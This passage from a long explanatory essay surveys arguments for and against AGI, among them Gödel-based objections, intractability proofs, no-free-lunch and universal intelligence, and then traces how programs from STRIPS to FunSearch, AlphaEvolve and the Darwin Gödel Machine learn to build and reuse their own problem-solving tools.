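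Marcus also wants world models, but disagrees with LeCun about what they should contain. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he argues that a world model needs explicit knowledge about time, space, causes, people and objects, in a form that a program can look up and reason with. He regards JEPA as another network that nobody can inspect. His proposal concerns self-knowledge as well as concepts, because a program that looks up its facts can detect that it has no entry for a certain lock, whereas a network may produce a plausible answer whether or not it has the relevant fact.

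While playing the games, Astra recorded objects, rules and planned moves in a compact notation of its own. Marcus responded on the day of Astra's launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), calling it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product works with symbolic world models. He did not accept that the result proves AGI, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. He thought the key question was how robust the new capability is.

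He made a broader claim in an interview published on 7 November, which Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports. He said that AI companies have surrounded their networks with conventional programming since late 2023 and do not want to admit it, which he blames on their pride and the appeal of a simple story to investors. Infobae adds an estimate by university researchers that 98.4% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around the basic agent loop. All of this code is part of the harness.

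This is weaker support for Marcus than it looks. A harness manages permissions, tools and memory, but expertise in the subject comes from the model. He originally argued for explicit knowledge that a machine reasons with, and Astra's notation is better evidence for that because it suggests that symbols help with unfamiliar problems. But the notation also creates a difficulty for him, because it suggests that a system built around a trained network can produce symbols when it needs them, perhaps without any symbolic component that engineers added. As Marcus complains, outsiders know too little about how Astra works to be sure.

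### Finding the question

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, takes a position between these critics and the companies that say AGI has arrived. In a January interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. But he was sure that large models will be a key component of AGI, and he rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

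In February he added that a general system that wins gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad should not still make mistakes in elementary mathematics. He also asked for originality. Sharma, in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, quotes him as saying that it is much harder to find the right question or hypothesis than to solve a conjecture. With the lettered lock, for example, someone who asks how to find the letters one at a time has already made much of the discovery, because the question contains the idea that the rings can be settled separately. Hassabis's demand for originality is therefore about forming concepts.

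Hassabis has proposed giving a system all the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and testing whether it could derive Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity, without hints. 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026) reports that he still required original thought when he spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* in October, and that he considered high scores on fixed sets of questions to be narrow optimisation. In February he had expected AGI in five to eight years, but in October he expected it in two or three, which 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives as 2028 or 2029.

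A system that passed this test would have formed new concepts beyond reasonable doubt, provided its training data included no later text. A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1901 than developers use today, so the system might fail because it had learned too little rather than because it lacked originality. The test also requires more than human breadth, since passing it would take a revolutionary breakthrough.

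## The view that no single machine will, or that the standard is wrong

This view covers two separate claims. One is that no single machine could ever match the breadth of human intelligence. The other is that matching it in one machine is the wrong goal, which could be true even if someone could build such a machine.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher Lucas (1961) concluded from this that no machine can equal a mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended similar arguments. Lucas's version goes roughly as follows.

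1. A machine that produces statements of arithmetic has finitely many rules and starting assumptions, so someone could write them down as a formal system, S.
2. Suppose S is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
3. Gödel's method yields a statement G that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict G. A consistent S therefore cannot prove G, and so G is true.
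4. The machine therefore cannot produce G as a truth.
5. A person who follows this reasoning can see that G is true.
6. The person can do something that the machine cannot, so the machine does not match her mind. The same steps apply to any other machine.

An engineer could add G to the machine's assumptions, but Lucas replies that this makes a different machine with a different unprovable statement. Turing had objected that a person beats only one machine at a time this way. Lucas thinks that is enough, because he asks whether "any, single, machine" could do everything a mind can.

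Step 5 is the weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and S can prove that conditional itself. To do better than the machine, the person must know that S is consistent. If S describes her own mind, she must know that her own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if she is such a system, she cannot prove hers.

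Lucas answers that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they give up when they notice them, and that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. But an assumption we need in order to think could still be false. Lucas mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives another example of mathematicians' fallibility, Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which nobody refuted until 1890.

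Penrose's 1994 version has the same gap. He supposes that a formal system F captures all his reasoning. Since he knows that his reasoning is sound, he knows that F is sound, and that it stays sound when he adds the assumption "I am F". He can then see the truth of a statement that the enlarged system cannot prove, although by assumption he is that system. He concludes that no such F exists. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the doubtful step is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound.

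*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a core objection to both arguments. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by either argument but disagree about what is wrong. Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Krajewski agrees with him in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (2020) that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine.

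Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would show little about breadth. Lucas grants that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and he calls the question that each machine cannot answer "niggling". The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that our own formal system, if we have one, may be too complicated for us ever to write out its Gödel sentence, G. If a machine could mend chairs, follow legal disputes and learn new trades, being unable to prove its own G would not make it narrower than a person.

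### A proof that learning is intractable

More recently, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build a system with human-like cognition by training it on human data. They call the task intractable, meaning that the computation it needs grows too fast to be practical as the problem gets larger. If each extra bit of input doubled the work, for example, a 100-bit input would take about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40,000 years on a machine that does a billion billion steps a second.

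They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, whose responses are human-like slightly more often than random choice would make them:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the size of the problem. If five of a hundred behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia has to beat that by ε(n). This margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. She also doesn't have to succeed every time. This standard is so low that a proof that nobody can meet it would be striking.

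The proof connects her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is told that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. Computer scientists have shown that this is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If Ingenia had a fast way of learning, she could run it on the strings and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she has no such method.

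Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of D changes. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be almost any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Records of chess games, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method that learned from human behaviour might therefore not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, where the strings are arbitrary.

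Guerzhoy shows that the proof would also rule out things machines can already learn. The mathematics stays the same if "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, replaces human-like cognition, yet neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Some human behaviour really is unlearnable. People can encrypt messages with a secret key, for example, and no amount of training would allow a network to predict the results. But another person couldn't predict them either, so this example doesn't repair the proof as an argument about breadth. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible, but his objection shows that the question depends on what human behaviour is like, which the proof leaves out. The theorem is also about imitating people, whereas a machine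 trained by reward might match what people can do without behaving as they would.

### Systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that AGI is impossible because nobody can write an adequate mathematical model of a human being in a changing environment. They rely on the concept of non-ergodic processes, in which you can't infer what will happen in one case over time from an average over many cases. In one of their examples, each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player loses about 5% a round in the long run, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

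Training reduces a model's average error on past examples. This guarantees something about later performance only if later situations come from the same distribution, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition. They are right about the guarantee, but its absence does not make success impossible. People also learn from a past that differs from their future, and they still cope with new situations.

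The two also answer the argument that a brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it. They say nobody could measure the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ particles. This is a good objection to copying a brain, but a machine can open a lettered lock without predicting how any particular person would open it.

Finally, they doubt the evidence from tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a well-known programming test, SWE-bench Verified, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. High scores on such a test are weak evidence of general ability, although some of the flaws lowered scores by rejecting correct programs. Astra's success at games whose rules it had to discover while playing is harder to attribute to memorised answers.

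### Whether people are general

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) object to using the breadth of human intelligence as the standard. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that human intelligence is specialised, because evolution prepared us for tasks that mattered to survival, such as moving around and understanding what we see. They say we think of ourselves as general because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

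Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but writing a program that plays much better is not particularly hard. They conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards. Some animals can also do things we cannot do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

The chess example is better evidence of limited depth than of limited breadth, because a person who will never play as well as a computer can still learn chess, carpentry and accounting. The animal example is more relevant, because it concerns a kind of task that people can hardly do at all. But asking whether a machine can match a person's breadth does not assume that people can do everything.

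Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate a reply like this and insist that the wording of a whole field's goal matters. A field that aims to match human abilities may neglect useful tasks that no human can do. That is a reason to aim for more than human breadth, but human breadth can still serve as a test.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem against any claim to complete generality. The theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, implies that no learning method is better than any other when we average over all possible problems and count each equally.

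A function that takes two bits, a and b, and returns one bit has four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11). Each input has two possible outputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. A learner sees the outputs for the first three inputs and has to predict the output for 11. Each row of this table gives one set of outputs the learner might see and the two functions that fit them.

| Outputs for 00, 01, 10 | Function if 11 gives 0 | Function if 11 gives 1 |
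|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | a and b |
| 0, 0, 1 | a but not b | a |
| 0, 1, 0 | b but not a | b |
| 0, 1, 1 | exactly one of a and b | a or b |
| 1, 0, 0 | neither a nor b | a equals b |
| 1, 0, 1 | not b | a or not b |
| 1, 1, 0 | not a | b or not a |
| 1, 1, 1 | not both a and b | always 1 |

Any prediction the learner makes for a row is right for one function and wrong for the other. Every method therefore gets exactly 8 of the 16 functions right, including one that always predicts the less common of the outputs seen so far.

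Another learner might prefer functions that depend on at most one bit. There are six of these: always 0, always 1, a, b, not a and not b. Each is in a different row, so the learner gets all six right. It gets only two of the other ten right, which makes eight again. But if the six simple functions make up 90% of the problems it meets, and the functions within each group are equally common, it is right 92% of the time. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the sixteen functions are no longer equally common.

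### General and universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that uses this kind of weighting. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, which here means anything that acts and receives observations and rewards.
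- μ is an environment, which takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can generate, with rewards scaled so that their total never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. An environment whose program is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much.
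- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments count for more, so the equal weighting behind the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply, and an agent that looks for simple patterns can score higher than one that does not. Goldfeder and colleagues still call the definition unfeasible, because no agent with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. But the weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments carries almost all the weight, though that number may still be far too large for any real agent. Nobody can compute K(μ) exactly, which is a more practical difficulty that Chollet's formula shares, and its value depends on the programming language. The measure also assumes that simplicity is the right thing to reward.

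The Decoder reports that in December 2025 Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and called brains "extremely general". Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns, but argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

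Each side relies on a standard of little use for comparing a machine with a person. If generality only requires being able to compute anything in principle, even untrained networks have it, given a suitable encoder and decoder. If it requires handling a large share of all possible functions, nothing will ever have it. There are 2^1,048,576 functions from 20 bits to one bit, and almost none of them can be described much more briefly than by listing every output. Failing to learn such a list doesn't make a person's intelligence narrow. The useful comparison is between the ranges of patterned problems that a person and a machine can learn to solve in a realistic time. Hassabis is right that this range can be wide without being universal.

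### Adaptability as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They do not specify what makes a task useful. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills, since a list of skills to test would never end. Chollet's measure is similar, but it also corrects for what a system already knew. Without that correction, a machine could score well because its makers had built in most of the method.

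The proposal also fits awkwardly with the group's slogan that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. The group argues that a system which spreads its resources over many tasks will do worse at each one than a specialist, and cites AlphaFold, which was designed to predict protein structures. Training on several tasks can also make a network worse at some of them when the tasks compete for its capacity. But the group allows for a single system that contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one, and it describes the brain in a similar way, as "a system of systems". A single learner that could produce a specialist for any human task would have more breadth than a person, even if no single specialist did.

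### General ability in a network

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that the breadth of human intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this *patchwork AGI*. In their example, agent A has to produce a financial report, which no agent in the group could do alone. It asks agent B to find news and company filings, agent C to extract the figures, and agent D to run code that analyses the trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

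They expect this partly for economic reasons. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so firms have an incentive to use cheaper specialists and software that sends each job to the right one. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. General ability might build up slowly as agents join, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. It might also arise without a coordinator, if agents borrow or buy skills from each other. People might not notice at first, because there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general.

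The economic case makes such networks plausible, but it does not show that they would have the breadth of human intelligence. The report on company finances needed four known skills, and someone had already built an agent for each. A lettered lock would be a better test if no agent in the network could already open one. The network would have to detect that it lacked this skill, and then either work out a method or train an agent to open the lock.

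People can also supply the missing ability. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the result is trivial if a human expert solves every difficult problem. They would still count the network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if it set the objectives, coordinated the work and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks. Under that rule, a network would still qualify if it hired someone to turn the rings of a lock, but not if it hired someone to work out how to find the letters.

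Such a network counts as one machine in a fair test only if someone fixes its boundary in advance. After that, only the network itself may create new members. Otherwise its owners could add a specialist after each failure, as with Descartes's bundle of parts. The network should also divide up a whole problem without help, and its members should be able to use what any one of them learns. A market that fails these conditions may be able to do more than any person, but so can a city, and we don't judge one person's intelligence by a city's range of trades.

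## How a machine can build its own problem-solving tools

A machine that tried things at random would eventually find any method it needed, but this could take a million billion trillion years, according to Minsky (1982) in *Why People Think Computers Can't*. He credited programs of the late 1950s with a better approach. The General Problem Solver, by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, compared its current state with its goal and used its rules to choose methods for that kind of difference. Its programmers specified what sorts of things to try without knowing which would work, so it could solve problems in ways they had not foreseen.

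A solution may work for only one problem. To build a tool, the machine also has to keep something from the solution that works on other problems, and it needs a test of what is worth keeping.

### Storing plans that worked

STRIPS was a planning program for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes between rooms. People had programmed the robot's basic actions and listed, for each one, what must be true beforehand, what the action makes true and what it makes false. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) extended STRIPS with a way to turn a finished plan into a new action, called a macro-operator.

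1. STRIPS works backwards from a goal. If the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2, the program looks for an action that would put the box in room 1, and finds pushing it through the door. That requires the robot to be in room 2, which becomes the next goal.
2. Once it has a complete plan, it replaces the particular boxes, doors and rooms with variables. Two variables stay tied together only where the plan depends on it.
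3. It stores the result in a table that shows which steps supply the conditions for later ones. The planner can then use the whole plan or only some of its steps.
4. It deletes a stored plan if a longer one contains it.

The second step can produce a plan more general than the original solution. STRIPS took a plan that pushed three boxes together and derived one that pushes a first box to a second and a third box to a fourth. It later used this plan on a problem with two separate pairs of boxes.

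STRIPS solved the three-box problem in 4 minutes 37 seconds with its stored plans and in 14 minutes 9 seconds without them. The next problem needed eleven actions, and STRIPS could not solve it without stored plans. In another series of problems it built up to a plan of nineteen actions. Generalised plans also helped when something went wrong. When a box blocked a door, the robot used the same plan with different rooms filled in and went round through a fourth room.

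The researchers still chose the problems and arranged them so that earlier solutions would help with later ones. STRIPS could combine the actions it had, but no combination would have let the robot lift a box.

A program can also search for macro-operators directly. *Macro-Operators* (1985) describes this approach for puzzles such as Rubik's Cube, where putting one piece in place usually disturbs the pieces already solved. A useful macro puts one more piece in place and restores the solved pieces by the end. A solver that judged each turn separately would reject such a sequence, because the cube looks further from solved halfway through.

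Soar, a general problem-solving program that dates from the early 1980s, learns in smaller units. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) says that Soar was originally meant to support many tasks and many methods. Suppose Soar controls a robot that has reached two doors, and no rule tells it which to take. It treats the choice as a separate problem and works out that the left door leads to the goal. It then traces which facts the answer depended on, such as which rooms the door connects, and leaves out the rest, such as how many boxes are in the room. From the relevant facts it builds a new rule, called a chunk, that makes the choice immediately next time. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1986) showed that Soar could also acquire macro-operators by chunking.

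### When a growing store slows the solver

Stored methods can slow a planner down, because it has to consider them even when they don't help. Finkelstein and Markovitch explain in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle* that macros add choices at each step and can make a solver much less efficient. Suppose a solver has four basic actions and the solution takes six steps, which gives 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. If it learns four macros that shorten the solution to three steps, it has eight choices at each step but only 8³ = 512 sequences to consider. If the macros don't help with this problem, the solution still takes six steps, and there are 8⁶ = 262,144 sequences.

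Steven Minton studied this difficulty, which became known as the utility problem, in the 1980s. *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (Minton, 1985) describes his program MORRIS, which kept a piece of a plan only if it came up often or helped with a hard part of a problem. His next system, PRODIGY, learned rules for making choices during a search. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) requires the total benefit of such a rule to exceed the total effort of checking whether it applies.

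For example, a rule might save two seconds of search whenever it applies but take 0.03 seconds to check at every decision. If it applies once in a hundred decisions, the solver spends three seconds checking to save two. The solver would be faster without the rule, even though the rule is correct.

As it worked, PRODIGY measured how much time each rule took to check and how much it saved, and discarded rules that took more time than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991) reports in *Book Review*, an assessment of Minton's 1988 book on the system, that PRODIGY usually kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules it solved problems two to three times as fast as before, close to the speedup from hand-written rules. Most of the useful rules came from choices that had failed or undone earlier progress.

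Zito-Wolf identifies a deeper limit that PRODIGY shares with STRIPS and Soar's chunking. These methods restate what the system already knows in a form that is quicker to use, so they cannot add anything that its knowledge does not imply. Useful discoveries are still possible within this limit. The domino argument about the cut chessboard follows from the rules of the puzzle, and restating its knowledge let STRIPS solve a problem it had failed at before. But the rules of a lettered lock do not imply that a badly made ring will bind at the right letter, so a machine has to learn that from the lock itself.

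### Skills with a start and a stop

Reinforcement learning can take in that kind of fact, because the system learns from what happens when it acts. Its counterpart to a macro-operator is the option, the kind of skill that Sutton's OaK agent would learn for itself. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three parts:

- I, the set of situations in which the option may start;
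- π, a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation;
- β, which gives the probability of stopping in each situation.

For the lettered lock, an option might start whenever the agent is holding the shackle. Its policy would be to keep pulling and turn one ring a letter at a time, and β would be 0 until the ring binds and 1 when it does. The simplest kind of macro-operator is a fixed sequence of actions, such as turning the ring seven letters. An option can respond to what happens as it runs, so the same one works whether the ring binds after two letters or twenty.

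The agent learns how good an option is from experience. Suppose it starts option o in situation s, and the option runs for k steps and ends in situation s′. The agent then updates its estimate Q(s, o) of the reward it can expect:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ].

Here r is the reward collected on the way, α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over the options o′ that the agent could start next. If finding one ring takes twenty small movements, a single update carries information about the outcome back across all twenty.

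Sutton and his colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated building with four rooms. They gave the agent options for walking to each doorway, and its estimates of the distance to a goal then spread one room at a time, instead of one square at a time as they would have with only basic moves. But the researchers, rather than the agent, had chosen the doorways as places worth reaching.

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017) describes a system that learns options without anyone specifying subgoals. It starts with a fixed number of options, whose policies and stopping conditions are arbitrary, and adjusts both to increase the reward. Without an added incentive to keep them longer, the options tend to shrink until each lasts a single step, because the agent loses no reward by choosing again at every step. Reward on one task does not by itself favour reusable skills. People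 still supply the reward and the basic actions, and usually the number of options.

### Libraries of programs

Library learning tests for reuse more explicitly. A system writes programs to solve a set of problems, looks for pieces of code that recur, and adds a piece to its library if that shortens the library and programs combined.

Suppose a routine takes 12 symbols to write and 2 symbols to call. If five programs need it, writing it out each time takes 5 × 12 = 60 symbols. Storing it once and calling it five times takes 12 + 5 × 2 = 22. If only one program needs it, storing and calling it takes 14 symbols, against 12 for writing it out. For n uses, the saving is

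12n − (12 + 2n) = 10n − 12,

which is positive from the second use onwards. The rule rewards routines that are long and often needed, and rejects a trick that worked once.

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong, Nye and colleagues, 2021) takes a small starting set of operations and a set of problems, each with examples of the right output. It then cycles through three stages.

In the solving stage, the system searches for programs that produce the right outputs. It tries them roughly in order of probability, using a neural network that estimates from the problem which operations are likely to be useful.

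In the compressing stage, DreamCoder rewrites the successful programs in many equivalent ways and looks for shared parts. This is harder than spotting repeated text, because programs can share a pattern even when their code looks different. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number both apply an operation to each item, but they may have no long passage in common. DreamCoder can find the shared pattern by searching a compact representation of about 10¹⁴ rewritten versions. It keeps a new routine if adding it makes the combined length of the library and the programs shorter.

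In the training stage, the neural network learns from problems the system has solved and from new ones the system creates by running random programs built from the library. The program that generates each new problem is also its answer. The cycle then repeats with a larger library and a better-trained network.

In one experiment, DreamCoder built a routine for finding the largest number in a list, then used it to build one for finding the nth largest. With that second routine, it learned to sort lists using a short program that finds the largest number, the second largest and so on. Written in the starting operations, the same program has 32 function calls, and the researchers estimate that a blind search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it. In another experiment, the system was given numerical examples of 60 physical laws from exam formula sheets and found 93% of the laws after eight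 cycles.

DreamCoder uses the network to address the utility problem. A larger library gives the search more choices at every point, and the network has to narrow them down. People still supplied the starting operations, the problems and the correct outputs. They also chose problems that shared structure, because otherwise there would have been nothing to compress.

### Language models that write their own tools

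Language models have made it much easier to search for candidate programs because they have already been trained on large amounts of code. *LILO* (Grand, Wong, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) adds a language model to a DreamCoder-like system. The model generates programs, a separate algorithm compresses them by extracting shared routines, and the model then gives each new routine a readable name and description. Most other systems skip the compression and use the model to choose what to store.

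*Voyager* (Wang, Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses GPT-4 to play the building game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the character's surroundings and possessions, such as making a stone pickaxe, and writes a program for it. The game runs the program, and GPT-4 receives any errors before trying again. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. If it is, the system stores the program with a description, and new programs can call it. For later tasks, the system retrieves stored programs whose descriptions resemble the task.

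Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many different items as the best earlier system in the comparison, without any change to GPT-4's weights. But it relied heavily on existing human work. GPT-4 had been trained on text about Minecraft, and people had written the functions for moving, mining and crafting that Voyager's programs used. Voyager was also tested in a game where success is easy to check.

Cai, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) separated making a tool from using it in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (LATM). An expensive model is given a few examples of a type of problem and writes a Python function to solve problems of that type. It tests the function on further examples and repairs it if necessary. A cheaper model then only has to translate each new problem into inputs for the function. On a task about finding meeting times, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 19% correct by step-by-step reasoning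 and 100% with a function that GPT-4 had written. The high cost of the first model is spread over every later use of the function, as with the 12-symbol routine. People had sorted the problems into types and supplied the worked examples.

More recent agents apply the idea to ordinary software. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has an agent explore a website and propose useful skills, such as searching a shop's orders by date. The agent practises each skill, turns successful attempts into a program and tests the program. On a standard set of simulated websites, agents with these programs completed 31.8% more tasks than agents without them.

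Anthropic introduced a common format for such knowledge, Agent Skills, in October 2025. A skill is a folder of instructions and, if needed, programs. The agent at first sees only a short description of each skill, and reads the rest when a task requires it. This saves tokens when the collection is large. Loading 200 skills of 2,000 tokens each would take 400,000 tokens, but loading a 50-token description of each takes only 10,000. Agents can also write skills, although people write many of them.

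Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRL*, combined a store of skills with reinforcement learning. Their system turns successful attempts into short strategies and failed attempts into warnings. It revises the store while training adjusts the model's weights, so the model learns to use the skills as the store grows. The reward still comes from tasks that people chose.

A skill saved in one of these stores is not necessarily useful. The model may have saved a method it would have produced anyway, or one that works only on the current problem, so experiments are needed to find out whether self-written skills help.

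### Evolving programs against a scorer

A system builds its library from problems it has already solved. For a problem that nobody has solved, it can start with a poor program and improve it through repeated changes, if something can score each version. Evolutionary search has worked this way for decades. It used to change programs at random, which usually broke them, but a language model can propose changes that make sense.

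*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) presents FunSearch, which works on one short function inside a human-written program.

1. The system picks two or so high-scoring versions of the function from its store and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model writes a new version in the same spirit.
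3. A scorer runs the program with the new function and measures the result. Versions that crash or run too long drop out.
4. The rest go into the store, which consists of several separate populations. From time to time the system empties the weakest ones and restarts them from the best programs elsewhere, so that the whole search does not settle on one idea.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set here is a collection of eight-digit lists, with every digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians want to find the largest possible one. The fixed part of the program went through all 6,561 lists in order of priority and added each one that kept the collection a cap set. The model wrote only the function that assigned the priorities. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, while the largest previously known had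 496. Four of 140 runs found one of that size.

The search keeps a program that builds the collection, so mathematicians can read the program and look for the idea behind it. But people had already done a large part of the work by reducing the problem to writing a priority function.

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, removed some of that preparation. The system can change whole files of code, uses stronger models and can optimize for several scores at once. One task was to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with as few multiplications of individual entries as possible. The school method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them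 takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

AlphaEvolve found an exact scheme, which anyone can check, for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. An earlier DeepMind program had reached 47 in 2022, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The new scheme works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger ones. For n by n matrices, the number of multiplications then grows roughly as n to the power 2.79, a small improvement on the power of 2.81 for Strassen's scheme.

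AlphaEvolve found the 48 products by making a better search tool. It started from a standard program that searches for schemes for multiplying matrices by numerical optimisation, and improved that program until it found one with 48 products. People had supplied the starting program, its representation of matrix multiplication and the scorer.

In both systems the language model's weights stay fixed, so the model learns nothing from thousands of attempts. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), by Yuksekgonul, Koceja, Li and colleagues, describes a system that instead trains the model by reinforcement learning while it works on a single problem. The training favours attempts that might produce one outstanding solution over attempts that are good on average. Using an openly available model, the system slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's result for a problem posed by Paul Erdős about how evenly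 two sets of numbers can be spread. Each trained model is specialised for one problem, and only the solution is meant to be kept.

### Programs that change how they learn

An agent can also apply this kind of search to itself. Around 1980, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO revised its own rules of thumb. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that edits the code of a programming agent. The system's name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's older design for a machine that would rewrite itself only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the new system tests its changes instead.

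It begins with one agent, a language model with a simple harness that can run commands and edit files. At each step it picks an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads records of its failures, proposes an improvement and rewrites its own harness. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks and goes into the archive if it still works as a programming agent. Weak versions stay available because a later improvement may build on them.

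After 80 such steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20% at the start. The changes included better ways of viewing and editing files, and a procedure for producing several solutions and choosing between them. Some of the tests in SWE-bench are faulty, but every version took the same tests, so the rise is still informative. The language model stayed the same throughout, and people wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping descendants.

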